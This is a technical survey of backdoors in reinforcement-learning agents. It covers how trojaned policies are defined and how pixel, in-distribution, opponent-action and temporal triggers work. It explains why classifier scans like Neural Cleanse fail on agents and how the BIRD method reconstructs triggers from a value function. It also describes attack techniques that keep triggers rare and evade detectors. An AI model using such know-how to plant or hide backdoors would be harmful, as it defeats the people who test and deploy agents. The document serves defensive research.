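# Detecting and removing trojans in sequential decision-making agents

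## What a trojaned policy is and what a defender can do about it

A trojan, or backdoor, is behaviour that an attacker plants in a neural network and that stays dormant until a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in the network's input. Researchers first demonstrated trojans in image classifiers, where a small mark on a picture can make the network output a label the attacker chose. Since 2019 they have shown that reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error to choose sequences of actions for tasks such as playing a game or steering a robot, can be trojaned too. A trojaned agent can pass every ordinary test and still drive into an obstacle when the trigger appears. Defenders try to find the trojan before deployment, detect when it becomes active, and block or erase the planted behaviour.

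### The agent and its task

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, the final report of the US government's TrojAI research programme, describes a small task called LavaWorld. An agent starts in the top-left corner of a grid and has to reach a goal square at the bottom right. A line of lava squares with one safe gap runs across the middle, and stepping into lava kills the agent. At each step the agent receives an observation, here the seven-by-seven block of squares in front of it, and chooses an action, such as turning or moving forward. The grid then enters a new state, and the agent receives a reward, a number that scores the step. One run from start to finish is an episode.

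The LavaWorld reward is 1 − 0.9·t/T if the agent reaches the goal at step t, where T is the maximum number of steps, and 0 otherwise, including when the agent dies in the lava. With a limit of 100 steps, an agent earns 0.82 for reaching the goal at step 20 and 0.28 for reaching it at step 80.

The standard formal model of such a task is the Markov decision process (S, A, P, R, γ). S is the set of states and A is the set of actions. P gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and R gives the reward. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less than near ones. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. The LavaWorld agent sees only part of the grid, so its task is strictly a partially observable Markov decision process, which adds a set Ω of possible observations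 and the probability of each.

The return is the discounted sum of rewards over an episode, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. Training adjusts the policy, π, to maximize the average return. The policy maps an observation to an action or to a probability for each action, and in deep reinforcement learning it is a neural network.

Many training algorithms fit a value network alongside the policy. Its output, V(s), predicts the return the agent can expect from state s if it keeps following its policy. A variant, Q(s, a), predicts the return if the agent first takes action a in state s. A well-fitted V is high when the LavaWorld agent stands next to the goal with plenty of steps left. The agent does not need V to act, so whoever publishes a policy can leave the value network out.

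### The definition

Chen, Chin and colleagues (2026), in *Plan2Cleanse*, split the states into two sets that do not overlap, normal and triggered, and attach a different rule to each:

$$
\pi_{\text{trojan}}(s)=
\begin{cases}
\pi_{\text{win}}(s), & s\in S_{\text{normal}}\\
\pi_{\text{fail}}(s), & s\in S_{\text{triggered}}
\end{cases}
$$

Here π_win is an ordinary competent policy and π_fail is whatever the attacker wants in its place. A trojaned LavaWorld agent walks through the gap to the goal in normal states and into the lava in triggered ones. Wang, Javed and colleagues (2021) wrote down an early version of the formula in *BACKDOORL* and noted that an explicit branch in the code would give the attack away. They instead trained one network to imitate both policies. Because a single set of weights produces both behaviours, nobody can find the switch between them by reading the program.

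An agent can stay triggered after the trigger has left its view. In a harder variant of LavaWorld, Reese and colleagues kept the planted behaviour active until the end of the episode, even after the agent had lost sight of the trigger. Wang and colleagues used a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, for the same purpose. The state s in the formula must therefore include the agent's memory or the relevant part of the history. A defender who inspects a single frame from the middle of a triggered episode may find nothing odd.

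The split into two rules is not enough for a useful attack, and Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019), in *TrojDRL*, add conditions on the return. Write J(π, E) for the expected return of policy π in environment E. Let E be the clean task, E′ the same task with the trigger present, π* a normally trained policy and π̃ the trojaned one. The attacker wants

$$
|J(\pi^*,E)-J(\tilde\pi,E)|<\varepsilon_1
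\quad\text{and}\quad
J(\pi^*,E)-J(\tilde\pi,E')\ \text{as large as possible.}
$$

A trojaned policy earns a near-normal return without the trigger and a much lower one with it. Kiourti and colleagues also require that the trigger barely affect the normal policy, so that |J(π*, E) − J(π*, E′)| < ε₂. This requirement matters because a trojan is a weakness that a comparable clean policy does not share. Any agent fails if the whole screen is blacked out, so that failure is not evidence of tampering.

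*BehaviorGuard* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) defines normality by actions instead of returns. The trojaned policy's action probabilities should be close to those of a clean policy on inputs without the trigger, and close to those of the attacker's target policy on inputs with it. A policy can match a clean policy's returns without matching its action probabilities. For example, two LavaWorld agents may reach the goal equally fast but assign different probabilities to the moves they rarely make. An attacker who matches only the return leaves that difference in place, and some defences depend on finding it.

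### Three kinds of trigger

The simplest trigger is a patch of pixels. Kiourti and colleagues trained agents on six Atari games, using a three-by-three square in the top-left corner of the screen as the trigger. For attacks that targeted one specific action, altering 20,000 of 80 million training states, or 0.025 per cent, was enough. Those agents chose the attacker's action 99 to 100 per cent of the time when the patch was present.

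In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle, Kiourti and colleagues also counted how many consecutive patched frames the agent survived before losing a life. The trojaned agents lasted 20 to 26 on average, roughly the time between two strokes of the paddle. A clean agent under the same patch lasted 723. Without the patch, the trojaned agents survived for 621 to 741 states and the clean one for 613. These differences mean little, because the spread within each group was several hundred states. All three conditions on the return hold very well here.

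A defender can't rely on catching triggers by looking for patterns that never occur in the ordinary environment, because a trigger can be a pattern that the environment does produce. Ashcraft and Karra (2021), in *Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers*, call a trigger in-distribution if its pattern lies inside Ω, the set of observations the environment can produce, and simple if it lies outside, like a grey square in the corner of Breakout. Their example of an in-distribution trigger uses a version of LavaWorld with three extra lava squares. When these form a cross or a T with the main line of lava, the attacker wants the agent to walk into that pattern instead of going to the goal. The trained agent reached the goal in 97 of 100 episodes without the trigger and entered the trigger's lava in 94 of 100 episodes with it.

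Ashcraft and Karra hypothesized that in-distribution triggers are harder to detect because most detectors look for some kind of anomaly. Their experiment shows only that an attacker can plant such a trigger. Reese and colleagues add that these triggers are more realistic because they don't require tampering with the signal between a sensor and the network, which an attacker will seldom be able to do. The drawback for the attacker is that a naturally occurring pattern can also appear by chance, so the agent may occasionally fail when no attacker is present.

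In a two-player game, the opponent's behaviour can serve as the trigger. Wang and colleagues showed this with simulated humanoid and four-legged "ant" bodies in wrestling and running contests. The attacker controls the opponent, which triggers the trojan by standing still for a while, and never tampers with the victim's observation. An opponent with a fixed policy is part of the environment from the victim's point of view, so the definitions above apply unchanged. The victim won the following share of games.

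| Game | Clean agent | Trojaned, no trigger | Trojaned, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal (ants) | 51.0% | 49.9% | 23.8% |
| Run to Goal (humanoids) | 47.4% | 47.1% | 9.9% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 49.5% | 49.9% | 17.0% |
| Sumo | 35.5% | 28.1% | 10.9% |

These results are weaker than the Atari ones. In Sumo, the trojaned agent's win rate is about seven points lower than the clean agent's even without the trigger, so its performance is only roughly normal. In the humanoid race, 69.3 per cent of games with the trigger ended in a tie and losses fell from 52.2 to 20.8 per cent, so a defender who counted only losses would have concluded that the trigger helped the agent.

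The categories overlap. An opponent-action trigger can also occur naturally, since a move such as standing still is legal, but it takes place over time. Yu and colleagues instead classify triggers by duration, as instant or sequential, and Chen and colleagues treat a patch as a sequence of length one.

### Why the usual suspect is a downloaded policy

Training a capable agent takes a lot of simulated experience, careful reward design and much tuning. Many users would rather pay someone else to do it or download a finished policy, and the published threat models assume this situation. Wang and colleagues describe a user who outsources the training or takes a pretrained policy from a developer. The developer can depart from honest training in any way, and the user can check the program's structure but cannot find a trojan by reading the weights. *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in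 Reinforcement Learning* (Bharti, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) assumes an adversary who publishes a seemingly well-behaved policy and a user without the resources to train a replacement. *BIRD* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2023) likewise treats trojans as a supply-chain threat.

Training in-house lowers the risk but does not remove it. Kiourti and colleagues also considered an attacker who controls only the environment, so that the client runs the training but receives tampered-with states and rewards. This attacker cannot choose the agent's actions, and the client can monitor the whole process. Yet in Breakout the resulting trojan was about as damaging as one from a dishonest trainer. This client has the training data, which the buyer of a finished policy almost never has. Most defences for agents assume the buyer's position, which is harder.

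### The defender's tasks and what each requires

A buyer can do three things about a suspect policy: decide whether it is trojaned before using it, monitor it in use and raise an alarm when the trojan is triggered during an episode, or repair it. The buyer can repair it by changing the weights, or by correcting the network's inputs or outputs without changing the weights.

Reese and colleagues point out that a detector can always miss a trojan, while a repair reduces ordinary performance somewhat, with no benefit if the policy was clean. Guo and Huang (2026), in *PolicyGuard*, distinguish methods that evaluate a whole policy or episode from methods that evaluate a single step. Only a step-level alarm comes early enough to stop the harmful action, and it has to work without information about later steps.

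A defender's options depend on their access to the policy. A defender who has the weights can look for statistical traces of tampering, compute gradients and retrain the policy. Without the weights, the policy is a black box that takes observations and returns actions, as when a vendor offers it only as an online service. A defender could use the value function to look for inputs that lower the expected return, but Guo, Li and colleagues (2022), in *PolicyCleanse*, and Guo and Huang assume that the defender cannot access it.

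A clean environment is a copy of the task that the defender knows to contain no trigger. It provides a record of normal behaviour to compare with later episodes. This assumption is less secure for in-distribution triggers, because nobody can guarantee that a natural pattern will never arise. A simulator gives more control, because the defender can restart from a chosen state, play the opponent's part and test many candidate triggers. *Plan2Cleanse* (Chen and colleagues) needs a simulator but not weights or clean data. The paper argues that this is reasonable because developers in robotics and communications already use simulators to stress-test policies.

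Some detectors also need reference agents, a collection of policies known to be clean or trojaned, to learn how the two differ. The TrojAI organisers trained such collections for their contestants. An ordinary buyer would have to train many agents on the same task, and the expense would be close to the one they avoided by downloading a policy.

A method can require different access to the target at different stages. The search in *PolicyCleanse* doesn't require the target's weights, because it only plays against the target and records the rewards, but the repair that follows does, because it trains the target further.

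### How to measure success

Two numbers describe the agent's own performance: clean return, which it collects without the trigger, and return under trigger, which it collects with the trigger present. In contests, the share of games won is used instead of return. Evaluations of a repair have to report both numbers, because a procedure that ruins the agent's ordinary play can also eliminate the gap between them.

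Detectors usually output a score, and the defender flags every case that scores above a threshold. The false alarm rate is the share of clean cases that get flagged. Yu and colleagues set their threshold at the 95th percentile of the scores from clean runs, which fixes the rate at about 5 per cent as long as later clean runs resemble the earlier ones. Whether a case is an episode or a step matters a great deal. If the rate were 5 per cent per step and steps were independent, a clean episode of 60 steps would set off at least one false alarm about 95 per cent of the time. For that reason, Yu and colleagues intervene only after several suspicious steps in a row.

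F1 combines precision, the share of flagged cases that are trojaned, with recall, the share of trojaned cases that the detector flags. It equals 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). F1 depends heavily on how common trojans are in the test set. If half the agents are trojaned, as roughly half of TrojAI's models were, a detector with 90 per cent recall and a 5 per cent false alarm rate has a precision of about 95 per cent and an F1 of 0.92. If one agent in a hundred is trojaned, the same detector's precision drops to about 15 per cent and its F1 to 0.26.

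AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, avoids this dependence. It is the probability that the detector scores a random trojaned case higher than a random clean one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect. AUC measures only how well the detector ranks cases, so it can't be used to choose a threshold.

Cross-entropy applies when the detector outputs a probability p that an agent is trojaned. The penalty is −ln p if the agent is trojaned and −ln(1 − p) if it is clean. The score is the average penalty over all agents, so lower is better. A detector that always answers 0.5 scores 0.69. For a clean agent, an answer of 0.9 gives a penalty of 2.3, and 0.999 gives 6.9. The penalty is infinite if the detector is certain and wrong. Reese and colleagues report that contestants soon learned to clip their probabilities away from 0 and 1, and spent much effort on calibration.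 The programme later made AUC its main measure.

Methods that search for a trigger need their own metric. Guo and colleagues run the same search many times with different random seeds and report the trigger detection success rate, which is the share of runs, rather than of agents, that find a working trigger. Even if each run has only a one in ten chance of success, twenty independent runs will find the trigger at least once with a probability of 88 per cent. The success rate is informative only when compared with how often the same search appears to find a trigger in agents known to be clean.

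## Why policies are harder to inspect than image classifiers

Several defences for agents adapt the method in *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019), which uses optimisation to reconstruct a trigger from a trained image classifier. The method remains a standard test for image models. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026), for example, runs it against a new attack on vision encoders. Most policies do not meet the conditions the method relies on.

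### How Neural Cleanse scans a classifier

The defender starts with a trained classifier and a set of clean images. Suppose an attacker has trained a traffic-sign classifier to output "speed limit" whenever a small white square appears in the corner. Adding the square to any image then produces that label. The other labels have no such trigger, so the defender would have to change much more of each image to produce one of them. The defender therefore looks for a label that can be produced with an unusually small change to the images.

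A candidate trigger consists of a pattern Δ of pixel colours and a mask m, which has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. Applying it to an image x gives x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ. For each label y, the defender solves

$$
\min_{m,\Delta}\ \sum_{x}\ell\big(y, f(x')\big)+\lambda\,|m|
$$

Here f is the classifier, ℓ measures how far its output is from y, and |m| is the sum of the mask values, roughly the number of pixels the patch covers. The weight λ sets how heavily the search penalises large patches. Wang, Yao and colleagues adjust λ during the search so that the patch makes the classifier label more than 99 per cent of the clean images as y.

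One run per label gives one patch size per label. The defender takes the median size and then the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the sizes from that median. The anomaly index of a label is

$$
\frac{|\text{size}-\text{median}|}{1.4826\times\text{MAD}}
$$

The constant makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation when the sizes follow a normal distribution. The defender flags a label if its patch is smaller than the median and its index is above 2.

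Wang, Yao and colleagues tested six trojaned models that recognised digits, traffic signs or faces. All six had an index above 3, while the clean versions were all below 2. The patch recovered from the digit model was in the same place as the attacker's and had a size of 12 pixels, compared with 16 for the original. In a face-recognition model with 1,283 labels, the scan also wrongly flagged 23 labels that the attacker had not targeted.

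*Pick your Poison* (2023) describes two further weaknesses of the search. It can find a patch that almost always makes the classifier output a label the attacker never targeted, such as a patch resembling an airplane that produces the label "airplane". It can also get stuck in a poor solution and miss the kind of patch it was built to find.

### What the scan needs

The scan needs a short list of labels because its running time grows with the number of labels. At 14.6 seconds per label, the face model with 1,283 labels took 5.2 hours. But with only two labels, the scan can never flag anything, because both patch sizes are equally far from the median and the index is always 1/1.4826, or 0.67.

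The scan also depends on the trigger being a small, fixed patch that works on every image. On traffic signs of 32 by 32 pixels, it stopped working once the attacker's square grew beyond 14 by 14. If a patch works only on images of certain classes, the scan must search separately for each pair of labels. Most labels must also be clean, since otherwise the trojaned ones are no longer outliers. With more than 8 of the 43 traffic-sign labels trojaned, the outlier test became unreliable, although the search still recovered the patches.

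Finally, inspecting an image classifier relies on errors being visible in a single output. If the classifier labels a stop sign "speed limit", the defender knows it is wrong. An Atari agent has a short list of actions, and its trigger may well be a small fixed patch, but there is no known correct action for each screen, so the defender can't check a single action in the same way. Agents that control a body or have memory also lack the short list or the fixed patch.

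### Early attempts on Atari agents

Kiourti and colleagues tried to apply the classifier defences available in 2019 to their trojaned Atari agents. One, spectral signatures, removes training examples that produce statistically unusual activations in the network's last layer, then retrains it. This requires the training data, which a buyer seldom has. Even with the data, Kiourti and colleagues could not see how to retrain the agent, because supervised training requires a correct action for each state, and further reinforcement learning would return the agent to an environment that might contain the trigger.

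Activation clustering also needs the training data. It assumes that a trojaned network chooses the target label for one reason on clean inputs and for another on triggered ones, so that the activations fall into two groups. The method failed on a Breakout agent with a single target action because too few of its training states contained the trigger to form a group. Even when triggered states made up 10 per cent of the data, they fell into one of the clean groups, because the agent already had two ordinary reasons for choosing that action. Clustering into three groups separated them, but a defender would not have known to use three.

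Kiourti and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on Breakout agents, treating each of the four actions as a label. For the agent with a single target action, it returned a patch close to the real trigger, judging by eye. For an agent that the trigger caused to act at random, it returned four different patches, one per action, and none matched the trigger. They had expected this, since no single action was the target.

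They conclude that classifier defences are not effective for agents. These tests don't support so broad a conclusion, because the scan found one of the two triggers. Later work gives it more support, though. Chen and colleagues found in *BIRD* that the scan detected trojans poorly across a wider range of policies.

### Delayed consequences

A wrong action may not affect the reward immediately. In LavaWorld, every step before the goal earns a reward of 0, whether the agent walks towards the gap or away from it. A trojaned agent that wanders for the whole episode earns the same rewards as a competent agent until the competent one reaches the goal. A defender who sees only a final reward of 0 must work out which of a hundred actions caused it, which is known as the temporal credit assignment problem.

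The action-value function Q gives an exact measure of the damage. Cui, Han and colleagues (2024), in *BadRL*, define the cost of a target action a† in state s as

$$
V_A(s)=Q^*(s,\pi^*(s))-Q^*(s,a^\dagger)
$$

where π* is the best policy and Q* its action-value function. Take LavaWorld with a limit of 100 steps and no discounting. An agent that turns the wrong way and then turns back loses two steps, which lowers its final reward by 0.018. An agent that steps into the lava loses everything it would have earned. The immediate reward is 0 in both cases, so only Q* tells the two mistakes apart, and a buyer does not have Q*.

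Guo and colleagues observed this delay in agents controlling simulated bodies. When they compared the accumulated rewards of an agent following the planted failing policy with those of a normal agent, the difference was hard to recognise at the first step but became clear after about 40 steps. Their detector therefore waits 50 steps after each candidate trigger before scoring the result.

An action can be statistically unusual without looking wrong. Guo and Huang flag individual steps by fitting a model of the agent's normal behaviour and measuring how uncertain that model is about each new step. This avoids the delay, but the defender must have a record of normal behaviour.

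### Triggers that testing almost never meets

Suppose the trigger is a particular sequence of ten opponent actions, with four choices at each step. There are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 possible sequences. If only one exact sequence works and each choice is independent and uniform, a random sequence matches about once in a million tries. A million tries have about a 61 per cent chance of finding the trigger, and reaching 95 per cent takes 3.1 million.

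The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. If the trojan also responds to a thousand sequences close to its trigger, about one try in a thousand succeeds. Each additional step in the sequence multiplies the number of tries by four. Chen and colleagues note in *Plan2Cleanse* that triggers can extend over tens or hundreds of steps.

A defender might instead wait for the trigger to turn up and look for a fall in the average return. Suppose it appears in one episode in 1,000 and costs 1 unit of return, and that returns have a standard deviation of 0.3. The average then falls by 0.001. The standard error of an average over n episodes is 0.3/√n, and the fall reaches 1.96 standard errors, the usual 5 per cent significance level, when

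$$
n=\left(\frac{1.96\times 0.3}{0.001}\right)^2\approx 346{,}000
$$

This calculation assumes that episodes are independent, that the defender already knows the clean average exactly, and that the trojan barely changes the standard deviation. Even under these assumptions, the test detects the trojan only about half the time, because the measured average is as likely to land above the threshold as below it. Raising the chance of detection to 80 per cent takes about 706,000 episodes.

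Counting very bad episodes can reveal rare disasters in far fewer episodes than comparing averages. In this example, a triggered episode falls 3.3 standard deviations below the usual return. If returns follow a normal distribution, clean episodes almost never fall that far, so the excess would show after roughly 7,000 episodes. But if a clean agent also fails for ordinary reasons, losing the full unit in 5 per cent of its episodes, the extra failures are hard to see among the others, and the defender again needs about 200,000 episodes. Ordinary testing cannot reveal a trigger that the attacker shows only after deployment.

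In *BadRL*, Cui and colleagues made triggers rarer still by showing them only in states where the wrong action would be especially harmful, whereas earlier attackers had shown the trigger at every step until the agent failed. The attacker tampered with 0.002 to 0.003 per cent of the training steps, roughly a tenth of the share in TrojDRL, the earlier attack by Kiourti and colleagues. The table gives the share of test steps on which the trigger appeared and the resulting loss of performance relative to a normal agent.

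| Game | Steps with trigger, BadRL | Steps with trigger, TrojDRL | Performance lost, BadRL | Performance lost, TrojDRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 4.69% | 12.47% | 100% | 87.8% |
| Breakout | 0.47% | 1.04% | 84.9% | 3.1% |
| Qbert | 0.99% | 2.02% | 75.9% | 5.4% |
| Space Invaders | 4.90% | 8.62% | 76.1% | 32.6% |

The comparison probably overstates *BadRL*'s advantage. TrojDRL's trigger nearly always produced the target action in the original experiments but only 27 per cent of the time in this Breakout test, most likely because it had the same tiny training budget as *BadRL*. The result still matters to a defender because a trigger on one step in 200 was enough to ruin the game in Breakout.

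Cui and colleagues also report that Neural Cleanse could not locate their trigger and that an existing sanitisation method could not block it. They fitted the trigger to the agent's learning process instead of choosing a patch by hand, and they argue that the resulting policy behaves too much like a clean one for the scan to distinguish the two. Their trigger is most likely to appear in states where a single mistake does a lot of harm, so a defender with a good estimate of Q could search those states first.

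Later attacks have moved from games to hardware. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) demonstrates printable triggers on a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot, although the attacker can alter only some of the robot's sensor inputs.

### Feedback

A classifier's test images stay the same whatever the classifier outputs, so a defender can optimise a patch over one fixed set. An agent's actions, however, change what it observes next. After a few triggered actions, the LavaWorld agent is in a different part of the grid, and observations from clean episodes no longer represent what it sees. The defender therefore has to run the environment again to test each candidate trigger. Most environments also provide no gradient, so a failed candidate gives little indication of how to improve the next one.

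The dynamics of the environment can also amplify a slight shift in an agent's behaviour into a catastrophe, as Yu and colleagues point out in *BehaviorGuard*. In a cooperative team, one trojaned agent can disrupt the coordination of all the others. A defender who dismisses small deviations may therefore miss one that leads to serious harm.

### Continuous actions

Kiourti and colleagues noted that all known defences relied on discrete outputs. They had not trojaned an agent with continuous actions but expected that someone could. Two years later, *BACKDOORL* showed that it was possible in humanoid contests. *TooBadRL* (2025) reported attack success rates of 97 to 98 per cent on Pendulum, BipedalWalker and Hopper, standard tasks in which the agent controls motors.

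An agent that controls motors has no list of labels to scan. A defender could make one by dividing each motor's range into levels, but the list grows quickly. A body with eight joints and four levels per joint has 65,536 combinations, and scanning them all would take 11 days at the face model's 14.6 seconds per label. Neighbouring combinations also produce nearly the same movement, so a small patch that shifts the agent from one to the next may be harmless.

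### Memory

In *Design of intentional backdoors in sequential models*, Yang, Iyer and colleagues (2019) trained an agent with a recurrent network to cross a grid full of holes. The agent sees only the three-by-three block around it. The user wants it to reach the top right corner, but the attacker wants it to reach the top left. In their demonstration, the trigger appears at step 12 and is gone by step 13, yet the agent heads for the attacker's corner for the rest of the episode. On a 19-by-19 grid with 19 holes, the agent reached that corner in 99.4 per cent of triggered episodes.

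A scan that changes one observation and checks the next action would miss a trojan whose effect is delayed. Yang and colleagues suggest that an attacker could add an incubation period, so that the agent changes its behaviour only when it reaches a critical decision. They did not build such an agent. To detect one, a defender would have to guess how long to watch the agent after each candidate trigger.

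The trigger can also extend over time. *A Temporal-Pattern Backdoor Attack to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) used a pattern across a sequence of observations to trojan an agent that schedules cloud-computing jobs. The attack succeeded 97.5 per cent of the time. Neural Cleanse has no patch to reconstruct in this case, because no single observation contains the trigger.

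### What makes policies easier to inspect

Defenders of agents also have some advantages. A classifier's defender needs labelled images to know when an output is wrong, whereas a task environment automatically scores every episode, so an agent's defender can use reward to measure harm. In *BIRD*, Chen and colleagues judge a candidate trigger by how far it lowers the agent's actual reward rather than by its size, because harmless noise can also produce a small patch. Delay is also less of a problem, because a failure that lasts 50 steps gives more evidence than a single wrong label.

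Measuring an agent's reward reveals only the harm that the reward function scores. A delivery robot that secretly photographs every house it passes may still deliver every parcel on time and earn its usual reward. Yu and colleagues warn that rewards can look normal while a trojan is active, in which case a reward-based detector would miss it.

A defender with a simulator can probe an agent as much as their computing budget allows, and Chen and colleagues note in *Plan2Cleanse* that the spread of digital twins, detailed simulations of particular real systems, is making simulators easier to obtain. About a million tries at the ten-step trigger, each followed by 50 steps of waiting, would take about 63 million simulated steps. That is fewer than the 80 million states on which Kiourti and colleagues trained one Atari agent, so brute force is possible for this trigger, though expensive for a buyer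 who could not afford to train an agent. A 20-step trigger would require about a trillion tries, so the defender needs a search that learns from its failures. Such searches have found opponent-action triggers.

Many policies are also small. The recurrent agent that Yang and colleagues examined had 96 memory units in two layers, few enough to plot one by one. In the trojaned agent, some units shifted when the trigger appeared and stayed shifted. Changing these units by hand switched the agent's destination without affecting its ability to avoid holes. The clean agent had no such units, but Yang and colleagues expected that a clean agent might need them for some tasks, such as a long U-turn out of a dead end.

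The trojaned agent also misbehaved without the trigger. On an empty 23-by-23 grid, unlike those it had trained on, it went to the attacker's corner every time, while the clean agent always reached the user's. The grid had no holes to rearrange, so all 1,000 trials were identical and amount to a single observation. On a 27-by-27 grid with 27 randomly placed holes, the trojaned agent reached the user's corner in 79.5 per cent of episodes and the clean agent in 99.8 per cent. Trying unfamiliar layouts is an easy test, although an attacker who trains on more varied layouts can probably make these untriggered failures rarer.

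## Reconstructing the trigger from the agent's value function

When a defender receives the value network along with the policy, the network's predictions of the agent's return can guide the search for the trigger. In *BIRD*, Chen and colleagues use these predictions to look for a change to the agent's observations that acts like the trigger. They assume that the defender also has a clean environment and enough computing power to test or fine-tune a policy, but not to train one from scratch. The defender knows nothing about the trigger, the planted action or how the attacker changed the rewards.

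### Why the value function might give the trigger away

Ordinary training discourages a planted action because the action reduces the agent's reward. In LavaWorld with a limit of 100 steps and a shortest route of 12 steps, the best possible return is 0.892, and an agent that steps into the lava gets none of it. To make the agent do so anyway, an attacker can alter the training rewards, for example by giving a reward of 2 for entering the lava while the trigger is in view. The value network learns from the same altered rewards, so it comes to predict a return of about 2 whenever the trigger is in view, which is higher than its prediction for any ordinary state.

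*BIRD* assumes that a trojaned agent's value function predicts the highest returns in triggered states, so the change to the observations that raises the prediction most should resemble the trigger. For a clean agent, Chen and colleagues expect the same search to find a change that either steers the agent towards better actions or has little effect.

Reconstructing the trigger from the value function suited the attacks known in 2023. In *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2024) report that two earlier attacks on the Atari game Qbert produced rewards as high as 6 and as low as −5, although the agent's normal rewards lie between 0 and 1. To explain why, they give an example in which one action ends the episode with no reward and the other earns a reward of 1 at every later step. With a discount factor of 0.99, the second action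 is worth 99, so an attacker who relies on fixed bonuses and penalties has to make them very large.

### How the search works

Let Δ be a perturbation with one entry for each pixel of the observation s. The basic objective is

$$
\max_{\Delta}\ \sum_{s}\rho^{\pi}(s)\sum_{a}\pi(a\mid s+\Delta)\,Q^{\pi}(s+\Delta,a)
$$

Here ρ^π(s) measures how often the policy π visits s, with later visits discounted. The inner sum is the return the agent predicts when it receives the perturbed observation and acts on it. The search therefore looks for a single perturbation that maximizes this predicted return across the states the agent normally visits.

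On its own, this objective tends to produce noise, so Chen and colleagues add two penalties:

$$
R_1(\Delta)=\sum_{i,j}|\Delta_{ij}|,\qquad
R_2(\Delta)=\sum_{i,j}(\Delta_{i+1,j}-\Delta_{ij})^2+(\Delta_{i,j+1}-\Delta_{ij})^2
$$

R₁ measures size, and R₂ measures how sharply neighbouring pixels differ. A solid three-by-three block of ones, away from the edge of the image, has R₁ = 9 and R₂ = 12. Nine isolated pixels of the same strength have the same R₁, but their R₂ is 36. Together, the penalties favour small, compact patches like those used in the known pixel attacks.

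Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so each entry of Δ must lie between −1 and 1. Chen and colleagues draw a number b_ij between 0 and 1 from a Beta distribution with parameters α and α + f_θ(s)_ij, and set Δ_ij = 2b_ij − 1. Here α is a constant, and f_θ is a small function with adjustable parameters θ that takes the observation s as input. Writing f for f_θ(s)_ij, the mean of b_ij is α/(2α + f), so the mean perturbation of a pixel is −f/(2α + f). With α = 1, an f of 0 leaves the pixel unchanged on average, an f of 2 darkens it by 0.5, and an f of −0.5 brightens it by 0.33. Because f_θ depends on s, the perturbation can in principle move or change shape from one observation to the next.

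The full objective combines these parts:

$$
\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho^{\pi}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\Delta\sim B_{\theta}(s)}\Big[\sum_a\pi(a\mid s+\Delta)\,Q^{\pi}(s+\Delta,a)-\lambda_1R_1(\Delta)-\lambda_2R_2(\Delta)\Big]
$$

B_θ(s) is the distribution of perturbations for observation s, and λ₁ and λ₂ weight the penalties. The paper has plus signs before the penalties, but because the objective is maximised, those terms act as penalties only if λ₁ and λ₂ are negative. The minus signs used here match the terms' stated purpose.

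Chen and colleagues solve this with REINFORCE, a standard policy-gradient algorithm. It samples perturbations, computes the bracketed score of each, and adjusts θ to make the high-scoring ones more likely:

$$
\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\big[\text{score}(\Delta)\,\nabla_\theta\log B_\theta(\Delta\mid s)\big]
$$

When the search ends, the defender takes the mean perturbation for each observation as the restored trigger.

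This procedure uses sampling and never computes a gradient through the value network. Following such a gradient could lead to an adversarial example, an input for which the network wrongly predicts a high value even though the agent's behavior doesn't change. Sampling makes these inputs harder to find but does not rule them out, because the procedure still scores each perturbed observation by the network's output.

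### Testing the restored trigger

A high predicted return is not enough to convict a policy. The defender next runs the agent in the clean environment for K episodes and records its average actual return, J̄(π). They then run another K episodes with the restored trigger added to every observation and record J̄(π, Δ). The test statistic is

$$
\varphi=\frac{\bar J(\pi,\Delta)-\bar J(\pi)}{J_{\max}}
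$$

where J_max is the largest difference in return that the environment allows. The defender flags the policy if φ is −0.9 or lower. A trojaned agent should therefore combine a higher predicted return with a much lower actual one.

In the LavaWorld example, J_max is 0.892. Suppose a trojaned agent and a clean agent both earn 0.88 without a perturbation. With its restored trigger, the trojaned agent earns 0.02, so φ = (0.02 − 0.88)/0.892 = −0.96 and the defender flags it. The clean agent earns 0.86 with the perturbation the search found for it, so φ = −0.02 and it passes.

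The threshold assumes a well-trained agent. A trojaned agent that takes 40 steps to reach the goal earns only 0.64, so even if the trigger eliminates its entire return, φ is −0.72. Chen and colleagues recommend a different threshold for weaker agents, but then the defender has to know how well the agent should perform.

The size of the collapse also differs between attacks. The table below gives the performance of the trojaned agents in their experiments, with and without the attacker's own trigger. The Atari scores are returns, and the others are shares of games won. The share lost is relative to the agent's clean performance.

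| Scenario | Without trigger | With trigger | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 298 | 8.0 | 97% |
| Space Invaders | 610 | 19 | 97% |
| Qbert | 13,488 | 150 | 99% |
| Seaquest | 1,719 | 146 | 92% |
| StarCraft team, QMIX | 74.4% | 6.5% | 91% |
| StarCraft team, COMA | 93.0% | 1.3% | 99% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 52.8% | 16.5% | 69% |
| Sumo | 28.9% | 11.2% | 61% |
| Run to Goal (ants) | 49.7% | 22.5% | 55% |

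QMIX and COMA are algorithms for training cooperative teams. A reconstructed trigger as harmful as the real one would reduce the agent's performance by more than 90 per cent in the first six scenarios, but it would not reduce the number of games won by that much in the three contests. The test uses rewards, which may not fall by the same proportion as wins, but a threshold of −0.9 is still an awkward choice for a game in which a good agent wins only half the time.

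### Detection results

For each of the nine scenarios, Chen and colleagues trained five trojaned and five clean policies and tested whether *BIRD* could tell them apart. They compared it with Neural Cleanse and with Pixel, a later method that also reconstructs triggers from image classifiers. Both baselines treated each action as a label and searched for an unusually small patch. Neither can handle opponent-action triggers, so the comparison covered only six scenarios. *BIRD* had a much higher F1 in all six.

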